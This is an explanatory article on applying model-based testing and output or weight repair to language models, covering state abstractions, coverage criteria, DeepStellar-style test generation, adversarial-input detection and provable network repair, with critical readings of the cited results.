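# Model-based test generation and output repair for large language models

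## What model-based testing and repair mean for a language model

In model-based testing, an engineer describes how a program should behave, usually as a small diagram of states, and a tool generates tests from that description. The idea dates from the 1970s, and commercial tools support it. A large language model (LLM), such as the one behind ChatGPT, is a neural network that writes text in response to input text called a prompt. Some researchers hope to apply the method to LLMs by building a small state machine that imitates the LLM, then using it to choose prompts that bring out errors and to help correct those errors.

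In this plan, "model" can mean the LLM or the small state machine, which is usually called the abstract model.

### Testing a turnstile

A subway turnstile has two states, Locked and Unlocked, and two inputs, a coin and a push on the arm, so four transitions describe it completely.

| State | Input | Expected result | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked | coin | the arm unlocks | Unlocked |
| Locked | push | the arm stays put | Locked |
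| Unlocked | coin | nothing changes | Unlocked |
| Unlocked | push | the arm turns, then locks | Locked |

Any path through this machine is a test. The inputs along the path are what to do to the real turnstile, and the third column gives the expected result at each step. The path "coin, push" visits both states but takes only two of the four transitions. A coverage criterion is a rule for measuring how much of the possible behaviour a set of tests exercises, and the choice of criterion can affect which faults the tests find. For example, a faulty turnstile in which a second coin locks the arm again would pass "coin, push", even though that test covers every state. It would fail "push, coin, coin, push", which covers all four transitions, because the arm would be locked at the last push.

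Another possible fault is that the turnstile stores the second coin as credit and lets an extra person through. The test "push, coin, coin, push" misses this fault because it ends before anyone tries the arm again. The test "coin, coin, push, push" catches it, even though both tests are the same length and cover every transition. So a coverage score is at best a rough guide to how many faults a set of tests can reveal.

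Utting, Pretschner and Legeard (2011), in *A taxonomy of model-based testing approaches*, divide the process into five steps. The engineer builds the model from the requirements, chooses a criterion such as coverage of all transitions, turns the criterion into specific goals ("reach Unlocked"), uses a tool to generate tests that meet the goals, and runs the tests. Running them requires an adaptor, which turns the abstract input "coin" into a real signal at the coin slot and turns the real response back into something comparable with the table. Utting and colleagues also advise keeping the test model fairly independent of the developers' design model, because otherwise an error in the design passes into the tests.

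The third column of the table is a test oracle, which decides whether an output is correct. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines it as a partial function from what happened in a test to true or false. It is partial because it gives no verdict for some tests. For a program that squares numbers, the oracle checks that the output equals the input times itself. An oracle is sound if it accepts only correct outputs, and complete if it accepts all of them. In general no oracle is both. The paper also defines a probabilistic oracle, which returns a number between 0 and 1. This kind is often more realistic for free text.

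When the correct output is unknown, a tester can use a metamorphic relation, which is a relation that should hold between the outputs for two related inputs. For example, a program that squares numbers should return the same result for 7 and −7, and a tester can check this without knowing that the result is 49. The check is weak on its own, because a broken program that returns 0 for every input also passes it.

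State machines in work on LLMs often include probabilities. A Markov chain is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving from each state to the next, which depend only on the current state. If nine in ten people at a locked turnstile pay and the tenth pushes the arm, the chain goes from Locked to Unlocked with probability 0.9 and stays at Locked with probability 0.1. The probability of a longer path is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so a failed push followed by a coin has probability 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. A hidden Markov model (HMM) is a Markov chain whose states are not observed but which emits observable symbols. For example, a guard in the next room might hear clicks and thuds and have to infer from them whether the arm is locked. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string and accepts or rejects it, such as one that accepts "yes" and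 "no" and rejects every other reply.

Ordinary model-based testing already uses Markov chains, but usually to describe the users. Utting and colleagues give the example of JUMBL, a University of Tennessee tool that generates tests from a chain of expected usage, with the most probable tests first. Such a chain doesn't include expected outputs, so it can supply the test "push at a locked arm" but not whether the arm should turn.

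### What changes with an LLM

An LLM writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far, and the system picks one. The chosen token joins the text, and the step repeats until the pick is a special token that ends the answer. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product over its tokens:

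p(y₁, …, y_T) = p(y₁ | y₀) × p(y₂ | y₀, y₁) × … × p(y_T | y₀, …, y_{T−1})

where y₀ is the prompt and y_T is the end token.

At each step the network also holds a vector of internal activations, its concrete state. For Llama-7b, a small LLM from 2023, this vector has 131,072 numbers per token, 4,096 for each of 32 layers, according to Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), who introduced *LUNA*, a framework for building abstract models of LLMs. A trace is the sequence of states that the LLM passes through on one input. An abstract state is a group of concrete states that the abstract model treats as one.

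Suppose an LLM is given the prompt "The capital of Australia is" and assigns "Canberra" a probability of 0.7 and "Sydney" 0.25. A setting called the temperature controls how randomly the LLM picks the next token. *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains that at any temperature above zero the pick is a weighted random draw, while at zero the LLM should in theory always pick the most likely token.

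In practice, some variation remains even at temperature zero. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports that when prompts were repeated at this setting, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in roughly 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. At 0.7, almost every run gave a new text. Both models are old, but *LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (2026) still treats the variation as a current problem for engineers. Part of the cause is hardware, such as the order in which a graphics processor finishes parallel work. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) traces the effect to small shifts in token probabilities between runs. These shifts are negligible for probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, which include the probabilities of the two cities in the example.

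A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a tester has to treat pass and fail as rates. If a prompt produces a wrong answer in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, twenty repeats catch the error with probability 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. It takes 59 repeats to reach 95%. Variation between runs doesn't always matter, because the wording can change while the property under test stays the same. In an experiment in *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025), GPT-5 wrote test cases for 43 requirements three times. The cases could differ from run to run, but the success rate was close to 96% each time.

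Ordinary model-based testing can handle systems that may respond differently to the same input. According to Utting and colleagues, either the test is a tree instead of a sequence, or the tool chooses each input based on what the system has done so far. The tree for a turnstile that sometimes jams has a few branches, while the tree for an LLM can branch at every token.

### Where the turnstile method breaks down

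The lack of a specification is probably a greater difficulty than randomness. The turnstile table came from requirements, but an LLM's behaviour comes from training, so researchers have to build the abstract model by running the LLM and recording what it does. The resulting model describes how the LLM actually behaves, errors included, rather than how it should behave. If the LLM regularly answers "Sydney", an accurate model also leads to "Sydney", and comparing the two reveals no error. This is an extreme case of the dependence that Utting and colleagues warn against.

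The judgement therefore has to come from outside. The usual way to add it is semantics binding, which assigns each abstract state or transition a number for how well the LLM performs there, such as the share of true answers. A person or another program must first judge those answers, so the abstract model can apply existing judgements to new cases but cannot replace the oracle.

Inputs are also harder to handle for an LLM than for a turnstile. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁵ possible prompts of ten tokens, most of them gibberish. Testers can cope with that number because they only ever sample, but the lack of labels on the arrows is a harder problem. Every arrow in the turnstile machine carries the input that triggers it, so a path is already a test. In a machine built from activations, an arrow records only that the LLM moved from one group of activation vectors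 to another while processing text. A tester who finds a path into a state with a bad record must still search for a prompt that drives the LLM along that path, which makes the adaptor much harder to build than the routine one for a turnstile.

The path may not even exist. Song and colleagues point out that each output of an LLM depends on all the previous outputs, whereas a Markov chain forgets everything except its current state. The chain can therefore string together steps that the LLM took on different occasions into a path that the LLM would never take. (Much of the earlier work that they build on studied recurrent networks that read a text and gave a single label, where at least the output was simple.)

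Finally, people disagree about what a correct answer is, or cannot tell yet. Song and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how the NASDAQ will move tomorrow and is told it will rise. Neither the question nor the available evidence settles whether that reply should pass. For advice, tone or a summary, the oracle is usually a person, and Barr and colleagues observe that correctness then becomes a subjective human assessment. Capitals, sums and programs that come with their own tests are much easier to check. Metamorphic relations help with cases in between, for example by requiring the same answer to two phrasings of one question. But an LLM can satisfy that relation and still be wrong, as when it names Sydney as the capital of Australia both times.

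### Three places for a repair

Suppose a test has made an LLM give the wrong answer "Sydney". One can correct the finished answer, intervene while the LLM is still writing, or change the network's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. The first two are output repair, because they fix one answer without changing the weights. Changing the weights so that the LLM stops making a given error is weight repair.

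Correcting a finished answer requires the text, a way to find the fault, and a way to produce a better version. The LLM that wrote the answer can do both the finding and the rewriting. Song and colleagues cite work by Madaan and colleagues in which LLMs criticise and then revise their own outputs. A large advantage of this method is that it works even when the tester can reach the LLM only through a website. However, it requires a second round of writing, and any error that the check misses stays in the answer.

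Intervening during generation means steering the choice of tokens, for example by lowering the probability of "Sydney" before the next token is chosen. Controlled decoding methods do this without changing the LLM's weights. Inference-Time Intervention, by Li and colleagues, instead shifts the activations in a direction associated with true answers. The repairer needs access to the probabilities or the activations, and has to act on an unfinished sentence, when it may not yet be clear that anything has gone wrong.

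A change to the weights applies to every later prompt, including prompts that the LLM used to answer well, so a weight repair needs a second set of tests to find what it broke.

An abstract model could plausibly help at all three places, mostly by locating the error. If its states have numbers attached, it can flag the point where the trace enters a state with a poor record, either during generation or in a finished answer. It doesn't supply the correct word, though. For example, a state machine can flag "Sydney" as a suspect answer for Australia's capital without containing any information about Canberra.

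### One sentence in LUNA

LUNA proposes using an abstract model of an LLM for test case generation and output repair in a single sentence. In section 5.4, Song and colleagues list both, along with online monitoring and fault localization, as directions in which their framework "can play roles". The example that follows, tracing an error back to the faulty tokens, is about fault localization. Their experiments test how well the framework detects abnormal behaviour, such as untrue answers, and they explicitly leave improving outputs to future work.

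The seven works they cite for the two ideas do not fill the gap. For test generation they cite DeepGauge and DeepHunter, which are about coverage in testing deep neural networks; CLEVER, which estimates a network's robustness with extreme value theory; and *Testing Deep Neural Networks* by Sun and colleagues. All four date from 2018 or 2019. For output repair they cite DeepRepair and AIRepair, which repair the neural network rather than a single answer, so "output repair" describes them poorly. They also cite a study by Huang and colleagues of bias in code written by LLMs. Only that study is about LLMs, and none of the seven works is about a state machine of an LLM.

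Some similar-sounding work uses LLMs to generate tests rather than testing the LLMs themselves. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Using Large Language Models*, Sanli, Kilincceker and Cetinkaya (2026) had LLMs generate model-based tests for two web applications and two hardware systems, and compared them with the output of an established tool. The systems under test are ordinary ones, so the difficulties about a missing state machine do not arise in the same form.

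Song and colleagues cite better precedents in their review of work on recurrent networks, the main networks for text before transformers. DeepStellar analysed recurrent networks with probabilistic state machines, and RNNRepair used an abstract model to guide repairs to them.

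## Test generation from a state model of a recurrent network

DeepStellar's method first appeared in DeepCruiser, a tool for testing speech-to-text programs that Du, Xie and colleagues introduced in *Deep Cruiser* (2018). The leading speech-to-text programs then ran on recurrent networks. A recurrent network reads its input piece by piece, for example a short slice of sound at a time, and carries a vector of numbers from each step to the next as its memory. This vector is its concrete state. If sᵢ is the state before step i, xᵢ the piece of input and yᵢ the output, then

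(sᵢ₊₁, yᵢ) = f(sᵢ, xᵢ)

where f is the network and s₀ is a vector of zeros. Everything that the network remembers of the recording is in sᵢ, so the next state depends only on the current state and the next slice of sound. That is already close to a state machine, except that the number of possible states is astronomical.

### From hidden states to a grid

Du and colleagues tested DeepSpeech 0.3.0, an open-source program from Mozilla whose state consists of 2,048 numbers. They ran it on a random fifth of its training recordings and saved every state, about 90 billion numbers in all. They then used principal component analysis to find the three directions in which the states varied most, and kept only each state's coordinates along those directions.

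Next they cut each of the three axes into m equal intervals between the lowest and highest values in the saved data. This gives m³ cells, and all concrete states in one cell count as one abstract state. Suppose every axis runs from −5 to 5 and m is 10. A state at (0.3, −2.6, 4.1) then shares its cell with every state whose first number lies between 0 and 1, second between −3 and −2, and third between 4 and 5. The training recordings reached 553 of the 1,000 cells with 10 intervals per axis, and 263,106 of the million cells with 100.

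The last step is to count transitions. The probability of moving from cell A to cell B is

Pr(A, B) = (recorded steps from A to B) / (recorded steps out of A)

so if four recorded steps leave A and one of them ends in B, the probability is 1/4. DeepCruiser keeps a separate count for each group of similar inputs, which makes its model a Markov decision process, meaning a Markov chain whose probabilities also depend on an input. A year later Du, Xie and colleagues, in *DeepStellar*, dropped the inputs and kept a plain Markov chain. Its arrows therefore have no labels, and in a short companion paper, *A Quantitative Analysis Framework for Recurrent Neural Network*, the same group listed adding them as future work.

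A grid is crude because it ignores where the states bunch together. Clustering would follow the data more closely, but Du and colleagues thought it would scale badly to networks of this size.

### What counts as covered

A turnstile has a fixed list of states to cover. Here the list comes from the training data. Let M be the set of cells that the training inputs reach and T the set that the tests reach. M₂ and T₂ are the corresponding sets of transitions, and |M| is the number of elements in M. The two simplest criteria are

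basic state coverage = |T ∩ M| / |M|

basic transition coverage = |T₂ ∩ M₂| / |M₂|

A test set that reaches 300 of the 553 cells has a basic state coverage of about 54%. As with the turnstile, transition coverage is stricter than state coverage.

Cells outside M don't count towards either score, although the network has had no practice there and may well make more errors. Both tools have a separate criterion for them. The distance between two cells is the number of intervals between them, added up over the axes. If Bₙ is the set of cells outside M that are at most n steps from the nearest cell in M, then

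n-step state boundary coverage = |T ∩ Bₙ| / |Bₙ|

Tests rarely get that far. The best strategy in the DeepStellar experiments reached 2% of the cells within three steps.

DeepStellar also has weighted versions of the first two criteria, in which some cells or transitions count for more than others:

weighted state coverage = (sum of w(s) over cells s in T ∩ M) / (sum of w(s) over cells s in M)

weighted transition coverage = (sum of w(s, s′) over transitions in T₂ ∩ M₂) / (sum of w(s, s′) over transitions in M₂)

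By default, a cell's weight is the share of saved states that fall in it, and a transition's weight is its probability. These weights were of little use for finding gaps. On a grid with 10 intervals per axis, 100 ordinary recordings reached 67.9% of the cells of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, an older version, but those cells held 99.7% of the weight. When Du and colleagues inverted the weights so that rare cells counted most, the same recordings scored 3.0%, leaving plenty of room for new tests to raise the score.

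Two of DeepCruiser's criteria use the inputs instead. Let I_M(s) and I_T(s) be the groups of inputs that the network receives in cell s during training and testing, respectively.

input space coverage = (sum of |I_T(s)| over cells s in T ∩ M) / (sum of |I_M(s)| over cells s in M)

weighted input coverage = (sum of Prₓ(s, s′)) / (sum of |I_M(s)| over cells s in M)

In the second formula, Prₓ(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′ on input x. The numerator sums over the cells s in T ∩ M, the inputs x that occur in s during both training and testing, and the cells s′ that the tests reach from s. A test set therefore scores higher if it also reaches the likely next cells. Du and colleagues did not test either criterion. Their experiments use only basic state coverage.

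### The generation loop

Both tools alter existing inputs and check which parts of the grid each altered version reaches, so neither has to pick a path through the grid and then find a recording that follows it. DeepCruiser's loop works as follows.

1. Put a set of seed recordings in a queue.
2. Take a recording from the queue.
3. Pick an alteration that the rules still allow for this recording, and a random strength for it. If none remains, return to step 2.
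4. Apply the alteration, run the network on the result, and record the trace.
5. If the transcript is wrong, report the altered recording as a failed test.
6. If the transcript is acceptable and the trace raises coverage, add the altered recording to the queue.
7. Return to step 2 until the time runs out.

A failed test leaves the loop at step 5, so further variants come only from recordings that the network still transcribes well. The loop uses coverage only to choose which of these recordings to alter again, not to determine whether a transcript is wrong.

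The alterations to a recording have to leave the words intact. DeepCruiser can add white noise, shift the pitch, change the speed or volume, and filter out high or low frequencies. It can also trim silence at either end and reduce the difference between loud and quiet passages. Each alteration is harmless when slight, but several in a row can make speech unintelligible even to people. Du and colleagues therefore limited the strength of each alteration and allowed at most one change each to volume, speed and clarity. They counted the frequency filters as volume changes and the pitch shift as a speed change.

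The metamorphic relation is that the altered recording should produce the same transcript as the seed. Because the seed comes with a correct transcript, the tool can also measure the error. The word error rate is the number of words that the program inserts, drops or replaces, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the program transcribes "this book is about science" as "this book is about silence", it gets one word in five wrong, so the rate is 20%. A test fails when the rate exceeds a chosen threshold. A faint or noisy seed can cause false alarms, so the researchers checked their seeds by ear.

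### Results on speech

DeepSpeech 0.3.0 had a word error rate of 11% on a standard set of clear recordings. In their first experiment, Du and colleagues chose 100 recordings that DeepSpeech transcribed perfectly and made 10,000 altered versions of them. They compared each version with its original using the Jaccard index, which is the number of cells that both traces visit divided by the number that either visits. Versions with more transcription errors tended to share fewer cells with the original.

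Du and colleagues called this a strong correlation. When they measured it for DeepStellar, with a similar set of altered recordings, the rank correlation on a 10-interval grid was −0.52, which is moderate. Noise level may also explain the correlation, since louder noise disturbs more of the network's states and garbles more words. The two would then move together even if the cells carried no particular information about errors.

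The main experiment ran the loop for 12 hours from 100 seeds, guided by basic state coverage.

| Intervals per axis | Cells reached in training | Coverage by the seeds | Coverage after 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 553 | 26.1% | 43.2% |
| 20 | 3,291 | 20.1% | 40.5% |
| 50 | 40,589 | 12.3% | 36.2% |
| 100 | 263,106 | 5.5% | 28.4% |

Coverage clearly rose, but how much the guidance contributed is unknown because the experiment had no baseline. Twelve hours of unguided alterations would also have raised coverage. Du and colleagues did not report how many errors they found. They reported the average word error rate of the generated recordings, which was higher on finer grids, and concluded that finer grids expose more errors.

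The error rate may also have risen because recordings were altered more than once, with little guidance from the grid. On the finest grid, more than 85% of the altered versions in an earlier test had a Jaccard index of 0.1 or less with their originals. Almost any alteration therefore counts as new on that grid, so a large share of the altered recordings probably join the queue and can be altered again. These repeated alterations would raise the error rate by themselves.

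### Results on handwritten digits

DeepStellar compared its method with others on pictures rather than speech. A recurrent network can read a picture as a sequence, for example row by row. Du and colleagues trained two small recurrent networks, of the common LSTM and GRU designs, to recognise handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection. Each had a state of only 128 numbers and an accuracy between 98% and 99%. The loop altered pictures in ways that should leave the digit recognisable to a person, so the correct answer for each altered picture was its seed's label.

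One baseline was random testing without coverage guidance. The other was DeepTest, an earlier tool that treats each time step of a recurrent network as a separate layer and measures which neurons the tests activate. Every method started from the same 100 pictures and ran for six hours, and the results are averages of five runs.

| Method | Cells covered (LSTM) | Transitions covered (LSTM) | Misread pictures (LSTM) | Misread pictures (GRU) |
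|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided by states | 97.8% | 53.4% | 87,596 | 69,777 |
| Guided by transitions | 97.8% | 96.4% | 41,614 | 35,228 |
| Random | 86.2% | 73.9% | 2,219 | 19,738 |
| DeepTest | 65.4% | 26.2% | 300 | 244 |

In the companion paper, Du and colleagues summarise this as 3 to 40 times as many errors as random testing and around 300 times as many as DeepTest. This is the best evidence in either project that a state model helps to generate tests, since each method had the same seeds and the same amount of time. The factor of 40 is fragile, though, because it comes from the LSTM network, where random testing did nine times worse than on the GRU network, although the two networks were about equally accurate. The researchers do not explain that gap.

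The table also bears on a later dispute over whether coverage predicts faults. Random testing covered more transitions of the LSTM network than state guidance did, yet found a small fraction of the errors. Transition guidance covered nearly everything but found about half as many errors as state guidance. Du and colleagues concluded that the benefit comes from reaching new states, which fits the numbers. If so, a higher score on transition coverage, the stricter criterion, does not indicate a better test set.

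The 87,596 errors are also hard to interpret. All are misread variants of 100 pictures of digits, almost 900 per picture on average, and many probably share a cause. The number of distinct weaknesses would be more useful to a developer, but nobody counted them.

### Detecting adversarial inputs

DeepStellar also uses the grid to detect adversarial inputs, which an attacker has altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make the network get them wrong. Suppose a network transcribes a recording as "open the door". If someone really said that, the network's trace should resemble its trace for any other clear recording of the same words. The two traces are likely to differ more if the recording is an attack built on some other sentence.

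The detector therefore has a text-to-speech program read the transcript aloud, runs the network on that reference recording, and compares the traces of the original and reference recordings by the Jaccard index of their cells or transitions. For example, on a very coarse grid, "this book is about science" and "this book is about literature" have a similarity of 0.71 for cells and 0.64 for transitions. A simple classifier, trained on benign and adversarial examples, learns how similar the traces should be. For digits, the references are training images with the label the network predicted.

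To test this on speech, Du and colleagues attacked DeepSpeech 0.1.1, whose state has 4,096 numbers. They altered 100 recordings so that the program would transcribe them as each of 11 commands, which took about 12 days on four graphics processors. They trained the classifier on eight commands and tested it on the other three. The best ROC AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.97 for the LSTM digit network against one type of attack and 0.93 against two others.

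The paper's introduction wrongly states these figures as detection rates, with DeepStellar detecting 89% and 97% of adversarial samples. An ROC AUC of 0.89 means that the detector rates a random adversarial recording as more suspicious than a random benign one 89% of the time. The share of adversarial samples it detects depends on how many false alarms its user accepts.

The result also depends heavily on the grid. Cell similarity gave the 0.89 with 10 intervals on each of three axes, but with 80 intervals it gave 0.50, which is chance. Transition similarity was at chance on 8 of the 13 grids. This is probably because two recordings of the same sentence share almost no cells on a fine grid, so every recording looks equally suspicious. The 0.89 is the best result from 26 combinations of grid and measure, so it probably overstates somewhat how well the method works.

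### Later uses of the same idea

Marble, a 2020 tool from some of the same researchers, used a probabilistic state model to estimate robustness, or how much an input can change before the network's answer changes. It refined its grid in stages instead of keeping it fixed. On text classifiers, this produced an accurate model more efficiently than refining cells at random.

DeepCruiser and DeepStellar use the state model only to evaluate alterations after the network has run. *Efficient Adversarial Sequence Generation for RNN with Symbolic Weighted Finite Automata* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2022) uses the model to choose the alterations. Its tool, AbASG, extracts a weighted automaton, a state machine that keeps a score for each state and updates the scores at every step. The arrows between states are labelled again, this time with weights that are functions of the input. When a sequence reaches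 a region that the automaton has no record of, all the scores drop to zero. The researchers noticed that the network was unusually easy to fool on such sequences, so AbASG looks for the point where the scores reach zero and alters the input there.

Ma and colleagues tested AbASG on simulated car trajectories that a network classifies as turning left, turning right or driving straight on. At the largest of three alteration sizes, AbASG succeeded in 53.7% of cases, compared with 25.2% for an existing attack called NewtonFool. They also report that AbASG was faster, but they exclude the seven minutes spent extracting the automaton, on the grounds that one extraction can serve any number of attacks.

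### Why the method suited these networks

The hidden states had 128 numbers for the digit networks and 2,048 or 4,096 for speech. Llama-7b's are much larger in total, but a single layer is no larger than the state of DeepSpeech 0.1.1, so size alone may be less of an obstacle than it seems. The greater difference is that a recurrent network's state is its whole memory, which makes grouping states a reasonable way to summarise what the network will do next. An LLM uses all the earlier tokens at every step, so the vector for the current token is only part of what determines the next one.

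Sound and pictures can also change by tiny amounts. A tester can lower the volume of a recording by 1%, then 2%, and be fairly sure that the words stay the same, so the loop always has more variants to try. Text changes by whole words or characters, and a single word such as "not" can reverse the correct answer. A tester who alters an LLM prompt therefore needs some way to check that each new version means the same thing.

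Finally, every seed came with a known transcript or label, so a program could judge tens of thousands of outputs without human review. This works because, in speech-to-text, each recording has essentially one correct transcript. When an LLM could give many acceptable answers, counting the words that differ from one of them would mark most of the others wrong.

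## Repairing the weights of a neural network

DeepStellar's tests found tens of thousands of misread digits but left the network unchanged. Researchers have tried two ways of correcting such a network. One is to trace each error back to the training data and retrain the network on better data. The other is to treat the weights as unknowns and solve for a small change that gives the right answers.

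### Tracing an error to the training data

*RNNRepair* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2021) took the first route. Like DeepStellar, it runs a recurrent network on its training data and groups the hidden states, but it uses clusters instead of a grid. To choose the number of clusters, it checks which label the network would give if it stopped at each hidden state. A cluster is stable if most of its states give the same label. The tool adds clusters until their average stability passes a threshold.

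Each abstract state therefore roughly indicates which answer the network currently favours. For example, partway through one picture of a digit, the network was in a cluster where 35% of the states gave the label 7 and 33% gave 8. By the last rows, it had reached a cluster where 97.7% gave 8.

The model also contains an index I, which maps each abstract state q and piece of input x to the set I(q, x) of training samples in which the network received x while in state q. Including the state helps the index separate different uses of the same word. For example, the network will usually be in different states when it receives the noun "point" in "a sharp point" and the verb in "point at people".

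RNNRepair uses this model for two kinds of repair. One corrects the network's classification of a whole sample, such as a 4 that it misclassifies as a 9.

1. Compare the trace of the misread picture with the traces of the training pictures, and select the most similar ones. Most of them turn out to be 9s, which probably explains the error.
2. Take the 4s among them and make variants, for example by rotating them slightly.
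3. Keep only variants whose traces are closer to the misread picture's than those of any of the selected 9s.
4. Add these variants to the training data and train the network again.

The misread picture itself never enters the training data.

Segment repair deals with errors caused by one rare piece of input. In one experiment, a network that judged whether sentences were positive or negative misclassified a positive sentence on reaching the word "lulz". The index showed that no training sentence had contained "lulz" in that state. RNNRepair flags any word with fewer than five entries in the index, inserts it at the corresponding place in some training sentences that have the correct label, and retrains the network. This assumes that inserting the word doesn't change the sentence's correct label, which is plausible for "lulz" but would be false for "not".

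For whole samples, Xie and colleagues took 23 handwritten digits that seven versions of a network all misclassified. With the help of the state model, they chose 161 new pictures, seven for each digit, added them to the training data, and trained 50 networks. On average, these networks classified 11.7 of the 23 digits correctly, compared with 4.3 after adding 161 randomly chosen variants and 1.3 after retraining on the original data.

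For segments, the advantage over random choice was smaller. The errors were 23 harmless comments that one network had flagged as toxic and 115 positive sentences that another had classed as negative. When RNNRepair inserted each suspect word into 45 sentences, it fixed 82% of the comment errors and 65% of the sentence errors. Inserting the words into randomly chosen sentences fixed 61% of each, so much of the benefit comes from inserting the word at all, whichever sentences are used. The index helped more when each word was inserted into only 15 sentences, fixing 52% of the sentence errors against 22% for random choice.

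Xie and colleagues excluded the opposite error, in which the network missed a toxic or negative text, because such errors usually come from the meaning of the whole sentence rather than from one word. Their results also cover only the known failures. The main paper doesn't report the retrained networks' accuracy on other inputs, so it is unclear whether the retraining introduced new errors.

They also claim that their analysis is much faster than earlier ways of finding influential training data. It took 1.16 seconds for all the errors in one experiment, compared with 70 seconds for the quicker of two established methods. But building the state model took another 76 seconds, so the analysis is faster overall only if a developer uses the state model more than once.

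PAFL, another tool for recurrent networks, converts the network into a probabilistic automaton and then locates faulty sequences of transitions, according to *Mutation-based Fault Localization of Deep Neural Networks* (2023). *Towards Interpreting Recurrent Neural Networks through Probabilistic Abstraction* (2019) had already shown how to extract such automata by clustering.

Locating faults in this way resembles a standard technique for ordinary programs, which ranks lines of code by how often they run in failing tests and how rarely in passing ones. One formula, Tarantula, divides the share of failing tests that use a line by the sum of that share and the corresponding share of passing tests. If the formula were applied to an automaton, a transition that occurs in 80% of failing traces and 20% of sound ones would score 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.8. A developer can use a high score to decide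 where to look, but the score doesn't prove that the transition causes the error or identify which weights to change.

### The smallest change that fixes an answer

The second approach starts from the weights. Suppose a simple network multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. With features (2, 1) and weights (1, −3), the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−3) = −1. The score should be at least 0.5, so it must rise by at least 1.5.

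Many changes to the weights would do this. The smallest in Euclidean length, the ordinary straight-line distance, is proportional to the features themselves:

change = 1.5 × (2, 1) / (2² + 1²) = (0.6, 0.3)

The new weights are (1.6, −2.7), and the score is now exactly 0.5.

The same weights apply to every other input. Suppose a second input, with features (3, 1.1), should have a negative score. Before the repair its score was 3 − 3.3 = −0.3, which was correct. After the repair it is 4.8 − 2.97 = 1.83, so the repair has created a new error. The second input's score changed more than the first's because its feature vector is longer and points in nearly the same direction.

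Other measures of size don't help here. The smallest change by the sum of the two adjustments is (0.75, 0), which moves the second score to 1.95. The smallest by the larger of the two adjustments is (0.5, 0.5), which moves it to 1.75. A small change to the weights is only a rough proxy for a small change in behaviour.

### Separating the switches from the values

In a deep network, even finding the smallest change is hard. Each unit in a layer computes a weighted sum and passes it through an activation function. A common choice, ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so it works like a switch. As long as no switch flips, the network's output is a linear function of its input, but a different combination of switch settings gives a different linear function.

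*Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) illustrates why repairing weights is difficult, using a network with one input and three hidden units. The network's graph consists of three straight pieces that meet at 0 and 1. Changing one weight from 1 to 2 alters the slope of the right-hand piece but also moves its start from 1 to 0.5, so an input of 0.7 would fall on a different piece. With many units, a solver would have to consider a huge number of such shifts, and the general problem is NP-hard even for a single layer.

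Sotoudeh and Thakur avoid the jumps by making two copies of the network. The activation copy only determines which switches are on. The value copy computes the output, but takes its switch settings from the activation copy. At first the copies have the same weights, so the pair behaves exactly like the original. The repair then changes only the value copy, so no switch can flip.

For a given input x, the output now depends linearly on the changes to any one layer:

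N′(x) = N(x) + J × Δ

where N(x) is the original output, Δ is the list of weight changes, and J records how much the output rises for each unit of change in each weight. For an ordinary network this formula is only an approximation. For the pair of copies it is exact, provided that the changes are confined to one layer. If two layers changed at once, the unknowns would multiply each other and the output would no longer be linear in them.

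In the example, the network gives −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. Suppose the outputs should lie between −1 and −0.8 and between −0.2 and 0, respectively. Three of the adjustable weights matter, and the requirements become

−1 ≤ −0.5 − 0.5Δ₂ ≤ −0.8

−0.2 ≤ −1 − 1.5Δ₂ + 1.5Δ₃ + Δ₄ ≤ 0

Finding the smallest Δ under such conditions is a linear program, which commercial software solves efficiently. The size of Δ must be measured as the sum of the absolute changes or as the largest single change, because Euclidean length is not linear. The smallest Δ by the sum is Δ₂ = 0.6, Δ₃ = 1.133 and Δ₄ = 0, which gives outputs of exactly −0.8 and −0.2. If no change to the chosen layer can meet the requirements, the solver proves it. Retraining can't prove this, because a failed attempt might only mean that the training settings were wrong.

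The drawback is that the repaired network, unlike an ordinary one, has two sets of weights and takes extra computation to run.

### Points and regions

A point repair guarantees the output for a finite list of inputs, while a region repair covers infinitely many, such as every degree of fog between a clear picture and a foggy one. For ReLU networks, a region repair reduces to a point repair with a longer list of points. The region divides into pieces on which the network is linear, and the output stays inside the required range throughout a piece if it does so at the piece's corners. The repair never moves the pieces, so the corners can be computed in advance.

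Suppose the example network should give an output from −0.8 to −0.4 for every input from 0.5 to 1.5. Two linear pieces cover that interval and meet at 1, so checking the outputs at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 is enough, with 1 counted twice because it belongs to both pieces. Lowering one weight by 0.2 changes these outputs to −0.4, −0.8 and −0.7, so the network's output is correct over the whole interval.

Point repair also works with smooth activation functions, where the value copy uses the tangent line at the point the activation copy has reached. Region repair needs activation functions made of straight pieces. In practice, the regions must also be thin, because the available tools could find the pieces quickly only along lines in large networks or on planes in medium-sized ones.

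### What the guarantee costs elsewhere

Sotoudeh and Thakur measured how much accuracy a network loses, after a repair, on inputs unlike those the repair was meant to fix. They call this loss drawdown. Their first test used SqueezeNet, a picture classifier with 727,626 weights. Before repair, it correctly classified 93.6% of ordinary pictures from nine classes but only 18.6% of 752 difficult ones. Provable repair corrected all 752 but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning, or training the existing network further on the faulty inputs, also corrected all 752 but lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 13.4 or 15.4 points, depending on the settings.

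The 5.3 figure is somewhat optimistic because it comes from the best of the repaired layers, and they compared the layers on the same ordinary pictures used to measure it. Repairs to earlier layers did far more damage. For two of the ten layers, the solver proved that no repair could correct the network's output for all 752 pictures.

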